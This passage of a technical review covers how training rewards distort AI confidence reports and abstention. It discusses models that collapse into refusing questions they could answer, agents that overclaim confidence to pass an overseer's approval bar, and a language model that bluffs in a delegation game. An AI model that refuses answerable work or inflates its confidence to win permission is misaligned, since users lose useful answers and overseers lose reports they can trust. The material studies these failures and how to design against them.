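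Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how this kind of training can make a model abstain even on questions it would almost certainly get right.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and abstaining earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 82%. The model has a 25% chance of being right on four-fifths of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering a hard question then loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of 0.145 points per question overall. Answering everything loses 2.355 points per question, and refusing everything earns 0. Switching from answering everything to refusing everything therefore achieves 94% of the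 possible improvement, and it doesn't require the model to tell easy questions from hard ones.

The same weights influence whether the model answers each question. Since most answers lose points, early training makes the model less inclined to answer easy questions as well as hard ones.

The model should then learn to separate the two kinds, but by this stage it has little to learn from. Let a be its probability of answering and m the average reward when it does, so that its expected reward is am. The probability a depends on an internal score v, which can be any number: a is close to 1 when v is large and close to 0 when v is very negative. A small change in v alters the expected reward in proportion to

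a(1 − a)m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when a is 50%, about 0.01 when a is 1%, and about 0.0001 when a is 0.01%. A model that rarely answers gets little evidence that answering would increase its reward.

Developers often add a term to the training objective that holds the model near its starting point. This term, the KL penalty, grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. If v started at v₀ and β is the strength of the penalty, the pull back towards v₀ is

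βa(1 − a)(v − v₀).

Che and colleagues point out that the pull towards the starting point contains the same factor, a(1 − a), as the learning signal. The distance v − v₀ keeps growing as the model drifts, but the factor shrinks much faster, so both the pull and the learning signal fade as refusal becomes nearly certain.

The KL penalty for refusing every question is also small. If the original model answered 88% of questions, the penalty is about 2.1β, or 0.02 points per question at a typical β of 0.01. In the example above, refusing avoids a loss of about 2 points per question.

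Meanwhile, the average reward rises from well below zero towards zero and wrong answers disappear, which looks like progress. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so doubling the training time about halves the loss. A developer would have to track how many questions the model still answers to notice the problem. The model can eventually recover by learning to tell questions apart, but the signals are so weak that this may take longer than any actual training run.

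### What the result requires

The proof needs three conditions, and in the models that Che and colleagues analyze, removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below the answering threshold.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.
- All questions share a limited internal signal for making that choice. If each question had its own adjustable score, the model would settle close to the rational threshold.

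Whether a model loses points by answering every question depends on the model, the questions and the penalty. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Claude Fable 5.1's answers gain points overall when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and lose points when it is 9. A developer who raises the penalty to make a model more careful may therefore create the condition for collapse.

The proof covers simplified models. It does not apply to ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to write answers and refusals, so the evidence about real models comes from experiments.

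### How a penalty of 4.5 turns into a penalty of 1

Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can make even a Brier reward encourage overclaiming, can also change the penalty. Once a model abstains most of the time, few groups contain more than one answer. If seven of eight responses abstain, the signal for the one answer is:

| The one answer | Reward | After subtracting the average | After dividing |
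|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 1 | −1 | −0.88 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 4.5 | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 9 | −9 | −7.88 | −2.65 |

After the division, a wrong answer counts as much as a right one, whatever the penalty. Training then pushes the model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but the model learns a threshold of 50%. On a question with a 60% chance of success, answering loses 1.2 points on average under the designed rule, yet training encourages it.

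This happens in full only when the model answers less than about once per group. When answers are more common, the push is in the right direction again. For questions between 50% and 82%, the two effects balance when the model answers very roughly once per group, so the group size determines how often it abstains on them. Che and colleagues checked the calculation by training a small decision component on fixed signals from a language model. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not change the push.

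### Collapse within ten steps

In their tests on whole language models, Che and colleagues used a method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so that step could not have caused the collapse. They used four hard trivia questions for every easy one, as in the example above, with a penalty of 4.5. All the questions were short. The first token of each response had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so they could measure the exact probability of answering.

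The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times with different random seeds. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

In a control run for each seed, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three control runs, so losses on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, both the reward signal and the KL pull were nearly zero.

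The collapsed model is an extreme case of underclaiming, or showing less ability than one has. An evaluator would conclude that it had almost no knowledge if they counted its right answers, or that it had almost stopped hallucinating if they counted only its wrong ones.

Che and colleagues ran the same training once on the 7-billion-parameter version. With the option to abstain, this model answered only about half of the easy questions even before training. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the average was 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. Because this was a single run, it's unclear how typical the late recovery is.

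Both models belong to the same family, and Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test models that can refuse in their own words at any point in a response.

Other experiments show similar failures, though. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, also without dividing by the standard deviation. Penalties of 1 to 5 worked well. Wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on everything, earning 0. It could have done much better, since the model trained at a penalty of 10 scores 0.559 per puzzle when the penalty is 20.

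A small reward for abstaining can have the same effect as a large penalty for errors. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so the model should have answered whenever it was more than 5% sure, but it abstained on 99.9% of the questions. When trained with no reward for abstaining, it got 49% right.

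The collapse did not occur when the model had already learned from 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches. Even a reward of 0.2 for abstaining then led to only 24% abstention. Without those examples, the model may have failed so often early in training that abstaining seemed better. Zhang and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation, which makes a reward difference of 0.05 count as much as a difference of 1 in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions.

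### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL also divides by the standard deviation and uses a KL penalty, but it collapsed only with the rule-based checker. Che and colleagues offer two reasons why it didn't collapse otherwise. First, the designed penalty was already 1, so turning it into 1 changed nothing. Second, answering everything probably didn't lose points in training, since retrieved documents make questions easier. With documents, the untrained Llama model already gave more right answers than wrong ones. The collapse with the rule-based checker fits this second explanation, because rejecting good answers would lower the measured accuracy and could turn a small average gain into a loss.

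The explanation fits the results without documents less well. The untrained Qwen model got 30.6% of the CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong, yet after training it still answered about a third of them, with 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong. If its training questions were just as hard, answering everything would also have lost points, but only about 0.17 per question at the start, compared with more than 2 in Che and colleagues' mix. A weaker push towards refusal may give a model enough time to learn which questions to answer.

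### Requiring an answer and a confidence

Che and colleagues propose fixing this by removing the option to abstain during training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence. Its reward is a version of "correctness plus Brier", which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty on the reported confidence. Che and colleagues give correctness twice the weight. Because right answers earn points, the model can't gain by failing on purpose, as it could under the Brier penalty alone. Whoever uses the model then withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Because the model never stops answering during training, it keeps getting evidence about which answers are right.

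On the 1.5B model, this raised the share of easy questions with confidence above the threshold from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run on the 7B model, the share reached 98%. The confidence came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show that a model would do as well when stating its confidence in words.

The reward must also vary over the whole range of reported confidence, including below the threshold, where the user will withhold the answer anyway. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the Brier payoff constant below a threshold of 0.75, and an overconfident model's confidence fell to 0.7499 and stopped there. This clipped rule is still weakly proper, but below the threshold its constant payoff doesn't push confidence any lower.

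### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep abstention in training and adjust how strongly they encourage it on each question. They add 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstentions, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. This adds 0.5 when one attempt in four is right and subtracts 0.5 when three in four are. They add the term after dividing by the standard deviation, because including it in the reward also weakened the signal for right answers on hard questions.

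Pan and colleagues criticize the TruthRL reward for having a fixed threshold of 50%, but their own adjustment also changes sign at 50%. It strengthens the push on each side without moving the threshold. The adjustment also has no effect when a whole group abstains, because there are no attempts from which to estimate difficulty, so it offers little help to a model that has already collapsed into abstaining.

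The measured gains over TruthRL are small. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR improved the quality of abstentions on 17 of 31 datasets and accuracy on 11 of 24. Average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL. A version with 30% of the adjustment did worse than one with no adjustment, although half the adjustment worked about as well as the full one. Since Pan and colleagues trained each version only once, chance may explain much of the variation in these results.

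Zhang and colleagues also base the reward for abstaining on difficulty, but they estimate each question's difficulty before training and adjust the reward as training proceeds. If the model abstains more than expected, the reward falls and can become negative, which discourages a collapse into refusing nearly everything. Without the early examples, their model avoided this collapse, getting 46% of questions right and abstaining on 25%. With the examples, accuracy on answered questions rose from 56% to 66%, while overall accuracy fell from 55% to 53%. One drawback is that the reward changes during training, so an abstention no longer corresponds to a threshold that the designer chose.

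### Stating the target in the question

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead train one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user requests. The prompt includes a target p, such as 80%, and an instruction to answer only if the model is at least that confident. A wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) points, or 4 points at a target of 80%.

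An earlier attempt at this produced a model that ignored the target. He and colleagues attribute the failure to dividing by the standard deviation, and their explanation is not limited to rare answers. Whenever a group contains only two different rewards, the division removes the size of the gap between them. Most groups in training had only one or two different rewards, so the model got little information about how heavily errors were penalized.

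They removed the division, but penalties for high targets then dominated training. To limit this, they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, until a right answer scored 1 − p and a wrong one scored −p. This scaling doesn't change the threshold.

Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%, but at 90% it still answered too often. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, it averaged −0.107 across the targets, below the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining. He and colleagues did not test whether their method prevents collapse when answering everything loses many points.

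They did compare it with a model trained on correctness plus Brier, whose answers they withheld when its stated confidence was below the target. Training on correctness plus Brier is like training on all possible targets at once. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the scaled reward for answering at target p be y − p. A model with confidence c answers at every target up to c. Adding up its rewards over targets from 0 to c gives cy − c²/2, which is half of y − (c − y)², the correctness-plus-Brier reward.

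Averaged across the targets, the confidence report scored higher with the 4B model, 0.235 to 0.214, but the stated target scored higher with a 30B model, 0.261 to 0.236. He and colleagues trained each model only once. The reported confidences came only in steps of 10 percentage points, while the model trained on stated targets responded to much smaller changes in the target. However, a user of that model has to choose the target before seeing the answer and has to ask again to change it.

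## Confidence reports that also win approval or permission to act

A model trained with a Brier reward does best by stating its true confidence only if the statement earns it nothing else. Often it does earn something else. A chatbot that sounds sure may please the people who rate its answers, and a coding agent that claims 95% confidence may get permission to change a program without review. The payoff then has two parts,

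payoff = accuracy score + benefit from the report,

and the total can be improper even when the score is strictly proper.

### How a benefit changes the best report

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a forecaster about rain on the day of a town ceremony. If rain is likely enough, the mayor will move the ceremony from the park to a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. Suppose the cut-off is 50%, and a booking is worth as much to the forecaster as a 0.02 reduction in her Brier penalty. If she believes the chance of rain is 40%, forecasting 50% raises her expected penalty by 0.1², or 0.01, but secures the booking, which is worth 0.02 to her. She will report 50% whenever her belief is between about 36% and 50%.

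Keeping the cut-off secret weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Suppose the forecaster thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. Within that range, each percentage point she adds to her forecast raises her chance of the booking by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.001. If her honest forecast is 45%, the first point of exaggeration adds only 0.0001 to her expected penalty, so she gains by exaggerating. That added penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so she does best by reporting 50%.

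The same thing happens under any smooth, strictly proper score. The expected score is flat at the honest report, so a slight exaggeration barely lowers it, while the benefit starts to rise at once. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that for small benefits, the exaggeration is roughly the slope of the benefit divided by the curvature of the score. Under the Brier score, that is half the slope, so if the benefit rises in a straight line, everyone exaggerates by the same amount, and a reader who knows the amount can subtract it.

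Boutilier proves that a payment rewards honest reporting best only if it equals a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the resulting decision. In the example, the mayor would deduct 0.02 whenever she books the hall. She must know what the booking is worth to the forecaster, but she can keep her cut-off secret as long as the forecaster trusts her to make the deduction. If the mayor knows each decision's benefit to the forecaster only to within a range of 0.01, the forecaster can gain at most 0.02 by misreporting, and under the Brier score will shift the forecast by at most about 14 percentage points.

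Even a forecaster who cares only about her score can gain from influencing a decision, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker chooses between an option with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome of the chosen option. If she forecasts honestly, the decision maker chooses the first option and her expected score is −0.69. If she claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses the second, and her expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's own. A more predictable outcome then helps them all equally, so no one gains by influencing the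 decision. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson tested the method only in a toy environment.

### Reward models that favor confident answers

Preference training rewards confident statements without scoring their accuracy. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and training pushes a language model towards responses that the reward model rates highly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this objective penalizes a gap between stated confidence and the truth. If ratings keep rising with confidence, the model gets the highest rating by reporting 100%, whatever its chance of being right.

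Adding a Brier term limits the exaggeration, but no finite weight on that term eliminates it. Suppose the rating rises linearly by 0.1 as stated confidence goes from 0% to 100%. With a Brier weight of 1, the best report is 5 points too high. Doubling the weight cuts this to 2.5 points.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favor confidence. They appended random confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, to responses from RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Low scores ran from 0 to 3 and high scores from 7 to 10. The first two columns below show how often each model gave the better response the higher reward. The last two show how often, between two identical copies of a response, the one with the high score got the higher reward.

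| Reward model | Better response wins, no scores | Better response wins, with low score against high | High score wins, better response | High score wins, worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, recalibrated | 82% | 69% | 64% | 38% |

Adding a random number to the end of each response reversed most of ArmoRM's rankings. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model that was trained directly on preferences and can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias.

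The last row shows the first of two fixes. Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further on examples in which high confidence earns more on the better response and less on the worse one. The second fix leaves the reward model alone. A program removes the confidence statement, gets a reward for the rest of the response, and compares it with a running average of past rewards. It then adds

2 × (reward − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5),

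with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes high confidence pay on responses that score above average and cost on the others.

Neither fix is a proper scoring rule for the probability of being right. The second adds a term that is linear in the stated confidence, so a model does best by stating 100% if it expects an above-average reward and 0% otherwise. Both fixes also judge an answer by the reward model's rating rather than by whether it is correct. This removes the need for an answer key but teaches the model to predict ratings.

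They still reduced expected calibration error (ECE). These are the results for Llama3-8B when it reasoned step by step, on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA):

| Training | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.437 | 54.8% | 0.193 | 71.0% |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.257 | 73.9% | 0.177 | 73.6% |
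| The same, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.255 | 74.3% | 0.265 | 71.9% |
| Recalibrated reward model | 0.191 | 77.0% | 0.156 | 73.5% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.155 | 76.4% | 0.117 | 71.9% |

The adjusted reward gave a lower calibration error than ordinary preference training in all 24 comparisons across two models, six datasets and two prompt styles. The recalibrated reward model did so in 23 of them.

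The evidence that preference training itself worsens calibration is weaker. Leng and colleagues describe this effect, but ordinary training raised the calibration error in only 11 of the 24 comparisons. One reason is that accuracy often improved, which brings it closer to the stated confidence of a model that always sounds sure. For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, the error rose above its starting level only when training included requests for confidence, which let the biased reward model reward statements of confidence directly.

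A lower calibration error also doesn't mean that the confidence reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, after training with the adjusted reward, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. When Leng and colleagues adapted the first fix to a Mistral-7B model trained directly on preferences, this figure rose from 53% to 72%, and the calibration error fell from 0.418 to 0.189.

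Newer reward models still have the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. It compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models favored a plain wrong answer over the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged instead, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

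Fein and colleagues also checked whether the confidence label (low, medium or high) that earned the most reward on each answer matched the answer's correctness. The correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then located a direction in each reward model's internal activity that tracked stated confidence and subtracted it. This raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but subtracting 1.5 times as much reduced it to 0.01. In the leading model, the full subtraction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so the correction has to be tuned for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not train language models on the corrected rewards, so the correction's effect on the confidence of a chatbot trained on them is unknown.

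A biased reward model can also raise stated confidence without further training. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If that reward rises with stated confidence, then the more responses the developer samples, the more confident the chosen one will tend to be, even though the model's chance of being right hasn't changed.

### A bar for permission to act

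An agent that needs permission to act has a similar incentive, but it gets the whole benefit once its report reaches the approval threshold. Suppose an AI agent reports its chance of completing a task, and an overseer uses the report to decide whether to let it act alone. To the overseer, a success is worth 1, a failure −4, and refusing 0, so the overseer wants to approve only agents with at least an 80% chance of success. The agent receives a Brier score, and approval is worth another 0.01 to it.

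The obvious bar, 80%, lets in every agent with a chance above 70%. An agent with a 75% chance that reports 80% loses an expected 0.05², or 0.0025, and gains 0.01. Overclaiming raises an agent's expected reward whenever its chance is less than 0.1 below the bar.

If the overseer raises the threshold to 90%, only agents that are more than 80% confident benefit from meeting it. Those between 80% and 90% report exactly 90%, and the rest report honestly.

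| True chance | Report with bar at 80% | Result | Report with bar at 90% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | Refused | 65% | Refused |
| 75% | 80% | Approved | 75% | Refused |
| 85% | 85% | Approved | 90% | Approved |
| 95% | 95% | Approved | 95% | Approved |

The higher bar sorts the agents perfectly, although half of those it lets in overclaim if their true chances are spread evenly. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth too much. The overseer finds the agent at the break-even point, here 80%, and sets the bar where overclaiming would cost that agent exactly what approval is worth. Under the Brier score, this gives

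bar = break-even chance + √(value of approval).

The right bar depends on the score. If approval is worth 0.01 under the logarithmic score, the bar should be at about 85.2%. A bar at 90% would wrongly refuse agents whose true confidence is between 80% and about 85.5%. The right bar does not depend on how many good and bad agents there are, so the overseer needs no statistics about them.

No approval rule can perfectly separate agents above a confidence threshold from those below it and also keep every report honest, because agents just below the threshold have a reason to overclaim. If agents reported honestly and the overseer approved at 80% but refused at 79%, an agent with 79% confidence could report 80%, losing 0.0001 in expected score but gaining 0.01 from approval.

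The approval rule can also be gradual. For example, the overseer could approve at random, with a probability that rises linearly from zero at a report of 85% to one at 90%. For an agent with a 79% chance, the best dishonest report is 89%. That report lowers the agent's expected score by 0.01 and brings an 80% chance of approval, worth 0.008, so the agent stays honest and forgoes approval. An agent with an 81% chance loses only 0.0081 by claiming 90% and gains the full 0.01 from certain approval, so it exaggerates.

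On this line, approval rises 20 percentage points for each point of confidence, the minimum slope that sorts perfectly here. For the Brier score, that minimum is 2 divided by the distance between the break-even chance and the bar, or 2/0.1. Suppose approval instead starts at 80% confidence and rises half as steeply. An agent with a 78% chance would then claim 83% and win approval 30% of the time, while one with an 82% chance would claim 87% and be refused 30% of the time. Errors do little harm when the slope is only slightly below the minimum. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the best rule's loss shrinks with the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall reduces the loss roughly eightfold.

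If approval is worth more than 0.04, no bar works, because even reporting 100% lowers the 80% agent's expected score by only 0.2², or 0.04. If approval is worth 0.05 and the bar is 100%, for example, every agent above about 78% would report 100%. The overseer can restore the 80% cut-off by randomly approving four in five reports of 100% and rejecting all lower ones, which reduces the expected value of reporting 100% to 0.04. All qualified agents then report 100%, and the overseer turns away a fifth of them.

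Whether the distorted reports do harm depends on who else uses them. If the overseer only grants or refuses permission, the exaggeration does no harm because the bar already allows for it. But a clinician who uses the same number to decide whom to treat first would take 90% at face value. If true chances are spread evenly, the agents that report exactly 90% succeed only 85% of the time. Because they all report the same number, nobody can recover each agent's true chance, as a reader could if every report were inflated by the same amount. The error also carries over into an average of several such reports, or an insurance premium based on one.

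An overseer who could deduct 0.01 for each approval, as in Boutilier's repair, would get honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the deduction would not improve the decisions about permission, so it's worth making only when someone else relies on the reports.

### What the bar depends on

The overseer has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If that value is really 0.02, a bar at 90% lets in every agent whose actual confidence is above about 76%. If it is 0.005, the same bar refuses every agent below about 83%. For a trained model, the value depends on the weights that training put on accuracy and on getting permission, which the overseer may know only roughly. A developer who can change those weights could lower the value of approval to 0.0025 and the bar to 85%, which would halve the largest exaggeration without changing which agents get in.

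The example also assumes that the overseer scores every report, including those from refused agents. This may be impossible if nobody attempts the refused tasks. Suppose a refused agent gets 0 while an approved one gets 0.01 minus its Brier penalty. Then even an agent with an 85% chance of success expects to lose about 0.12 by seeking approval, and only agents with a chance above roughly 99% would seek it. If an approved agent instead gets 1 minus the penalty, every agent gains from claiming at least 90%, including one certain to fail.

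Perfect sorting also requires an agent that compares all possible reports. With a sharp bar at 90%, an agent with an 85% chance gains nothing by moving its report from 85% to 86%, so an agent that adjusts its reports in small steps could stay honest and never get permission. But training usually involves some randomness, which can push reports above the bar. If the agent's reports follow a bell curve centered on 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one in six reaches the bar, and reinforcement learning will favor those. Lovén and colleagues prove that, with this kind of variation, training pushes the average report above the honest one.

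But the same randomness makes the chance of approval rise gradually with the average report, by at most about 8 percentage points per point of confidence. This is far below the 20 needed for perfect sorting. A sharp cut-off in the rules can therefore affect a model in training the way a gradual one would.

Lovén and Tarkoma claim the sorting result only for agents whose private knowledge is a single probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Real agents often also choose what to do. Lovén and colleagues describe an agent that reports honestly and meets the threshold by choosing a safer but less useful action over the best one. The overseer then sees accurate confidence and a high success rate, but gets less valuable work.

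Finally, the example involves only one decision. Over repeated tasks, an overseer could stop trusting an agent that fails too often, but this takes time. The number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many outcomes to detect.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied whether reputation alone keeps an agent honest when it earns a fee for every task a user delegates and gets no accuracy score. In their two-round model, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report, so bluffing would not harm the agent's reputation.

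They then put a language model in the agent's role with a simulated user and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, but low confidence on only about 2% of those it would probably complete. Where bluffing every time was the best strategy, it bluffed on 72% of the hard tasks. It estimated about a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, but she always did.

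The effect also appeared on real math questions, where the model estimated its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when it was asked directly and by 0.192 in the game. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0% in the game.

Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who treated the agent's reports in the first experiment as accurate would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the agent misreports would recover less than a third of that loss, because the agent gives the same confident report for both easy and hard tasks.

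## Numerical answers marked right within a tolerance, and unequal penalties for high and low

An honest report can fully convey a belief about a yes-or-no event with one probability, but a belief about a quantity, such as how long a task will take, is spread over many values, and a single number leaves most of that out. The best number to report depends on the payoff.

Suppose a model's belief about a task's duration in hours is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This belief is lopsided because the task can overrun by much more than it can finish early. The mode, or most likely duration, is 0.37 hours. The median is 1 hour, so the task is equally likely to take more or less time than that. The mean is 1.65 hours because a small chance of a very long task raises it.

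### The best answer under each payoff

If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty equals the variance of the belief plus the squared distance between the report and the belief's mean. As with the Brier score, only the second term depends on the report, so the best answer is the mean.

If the penalty is the absolute error, raising the reported time by a minute increases the penalty by a minute when the task turns out shorter and reduces it by a minute when the task turns out longer. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at the median, where the two outcomes are equally likely.

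Now suppose the penalty is 9 points for each minute too high and 1 point for each minute too low. If F is the chance that the task takes less time than reported, raising the report by a minute adds 9F to the expected penalty and subtracts 1 − F. These are equal when F is 10%, so the best report is the 10th percentile, or 0.28 hours. In general, if the penalty per unit is a for reports that are too high and b for reports that are too low, the best report is the quantile at b/(a + b).

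For a window payoff, let h be the largest error that still counts as right. Sliding the window upwards gains probability at the top edge and loses it at the bottom, so in the best position the belief is equally dense at both edges. For the belief above, this puts the best report at

√(0.135 + h²).

With a tolerance of 0.1 hours, a report of 0.38 hours, close to the mode, gets the highest expected score. The best report rises to 1.07 hours when the tolerance is 1 hour, and to 2.03 hours, which is above the mean, when the tolerance is 2 hours.

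A percentage tolerance allows a larger error for longer durations, which cancels the incentive to report a short one. If the report must be within 5% of the true duration, the best report is 0.999 hours, almost exactly the median.

| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | 9-to-1 penalty | Chance within 0.1 hours | Chance within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (10th percentile) | 6.55 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 12.3% | 1.8% |
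| 0.37 (mode) | 6.31 | 1.32 | 1.49 | 13.0% | 2.4% |
| 1.00 (median) | 5.09 | 1.13 | 3.03 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.65 (mean) | 4.67 | 1.26 | 6.31 | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The first three columns are average penalties, so lower is better. The same belief leads a model to answer 0.37 under the narrow window and 1.65 under squared error.

### Saying which number is wanted

None of these answers is dishonest, but each can mislead a reader who mistakes it for one of the others. If a manager adds up estimates for ten such tasks, the modes total 3.7 hours and the medians total 10, while the expected total is 16.5.

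Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, criticizes the common practice of asking for "a forecast" and then grading it with whatever error measure is available. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, a pessimist always forecast 0.05, and an optimist always forecast 5. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. When Gneiting divided the error by the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average, 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97.

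The statistician lost because she reported a different quantity from the one the scores rewarded. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either disclose the scoring formula in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a quantile, and use a score for which that quantity is the best report.

Small changes in the error formula can change the best report. By Gneiting's results, a report of 0.37 hours minimizes the average percentage error in the example above, because an underestimate can be off by at most 100% of the truth, while an overestimate has no such limit. Dividing the error by the estimate instead of the truth moves the best report to 2.72 hours. An evaluator who thinks only of "percentage accuracy" could therefore be rewarding a report of 0.37, 1 or 2.72 hours.

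Naming the quantity to report is not always enough, because no scoring function can reliably elicit some quantities. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode as one of them. A narrow tolerance window approximately elicits the mode, but when the window is narrow enough to be accurate, answers almost never earn the reward.

### Tolerances in chart questions

Benchmarks for reading values off charts usually accept any number within 5% of the right one. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ten chart benchmarks and models that use this tolerance, including the widely used ChartQA and PlotQA. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies it.

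The rule gave odd results when the answer was a year. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that it would accept 1995 when the correct answer is 2008. Every year from 1908 to 2108 is within 5% of 2008. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% margin for other numbers but requires years to match exactly.

For most chart values, the tolerance barely changes the best answer. A model that can read a bar to within a few percent has a narrow, fairly symmetric belief about its value, so the mean, median and mode of that belief almost coincide. Values near zero are the exception. Suppose a chart's axis runs from −10 to 10, and the model can read any bar with a standard deviation of 0.2. If it reads a bar as 10, its best report is 9.98. If it reads a bar as 0.5, its best report is about 0.57, because the tolerance is wider for larger true values. Reporting 0.57 instead of 0.5 raises the chance of a pass only from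 10.0% to 10.7%, so the incentive is weak, and accuracy figures alone could not show whether any model has responded to it.

A model also loses nothing by rounding 103 to 100. The right tolerance depends on how accurately anyone could read the chart. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) tested people on charts without printed values, found that their estimates were consistently within 2%, and used that as its tolerance.

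### Tolerances as training rewards

Developers also use such tolerances to train models. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) rewards a model for medical calculations within 1% of the correct answer. Each calculation has a definite answer, and the tolerance allows for rounding, so it should cause little distortion.

Forecasts are different, because the uncertainty remains even if the model reasons perfectly. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained language models to predict how long New York transit incidents would last from the text of service alerts. The durations are very lopsided, with a median of 13 minutes and a mean of 42.6. Their best run at the 5-minute mark used a reward that falls from 1 for an exact answer to 0 for an error of 10 minutes or more:

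| Method | Within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 10-minute tolerance | 47.1% | 79.1% | 39.9 | 19,443 |
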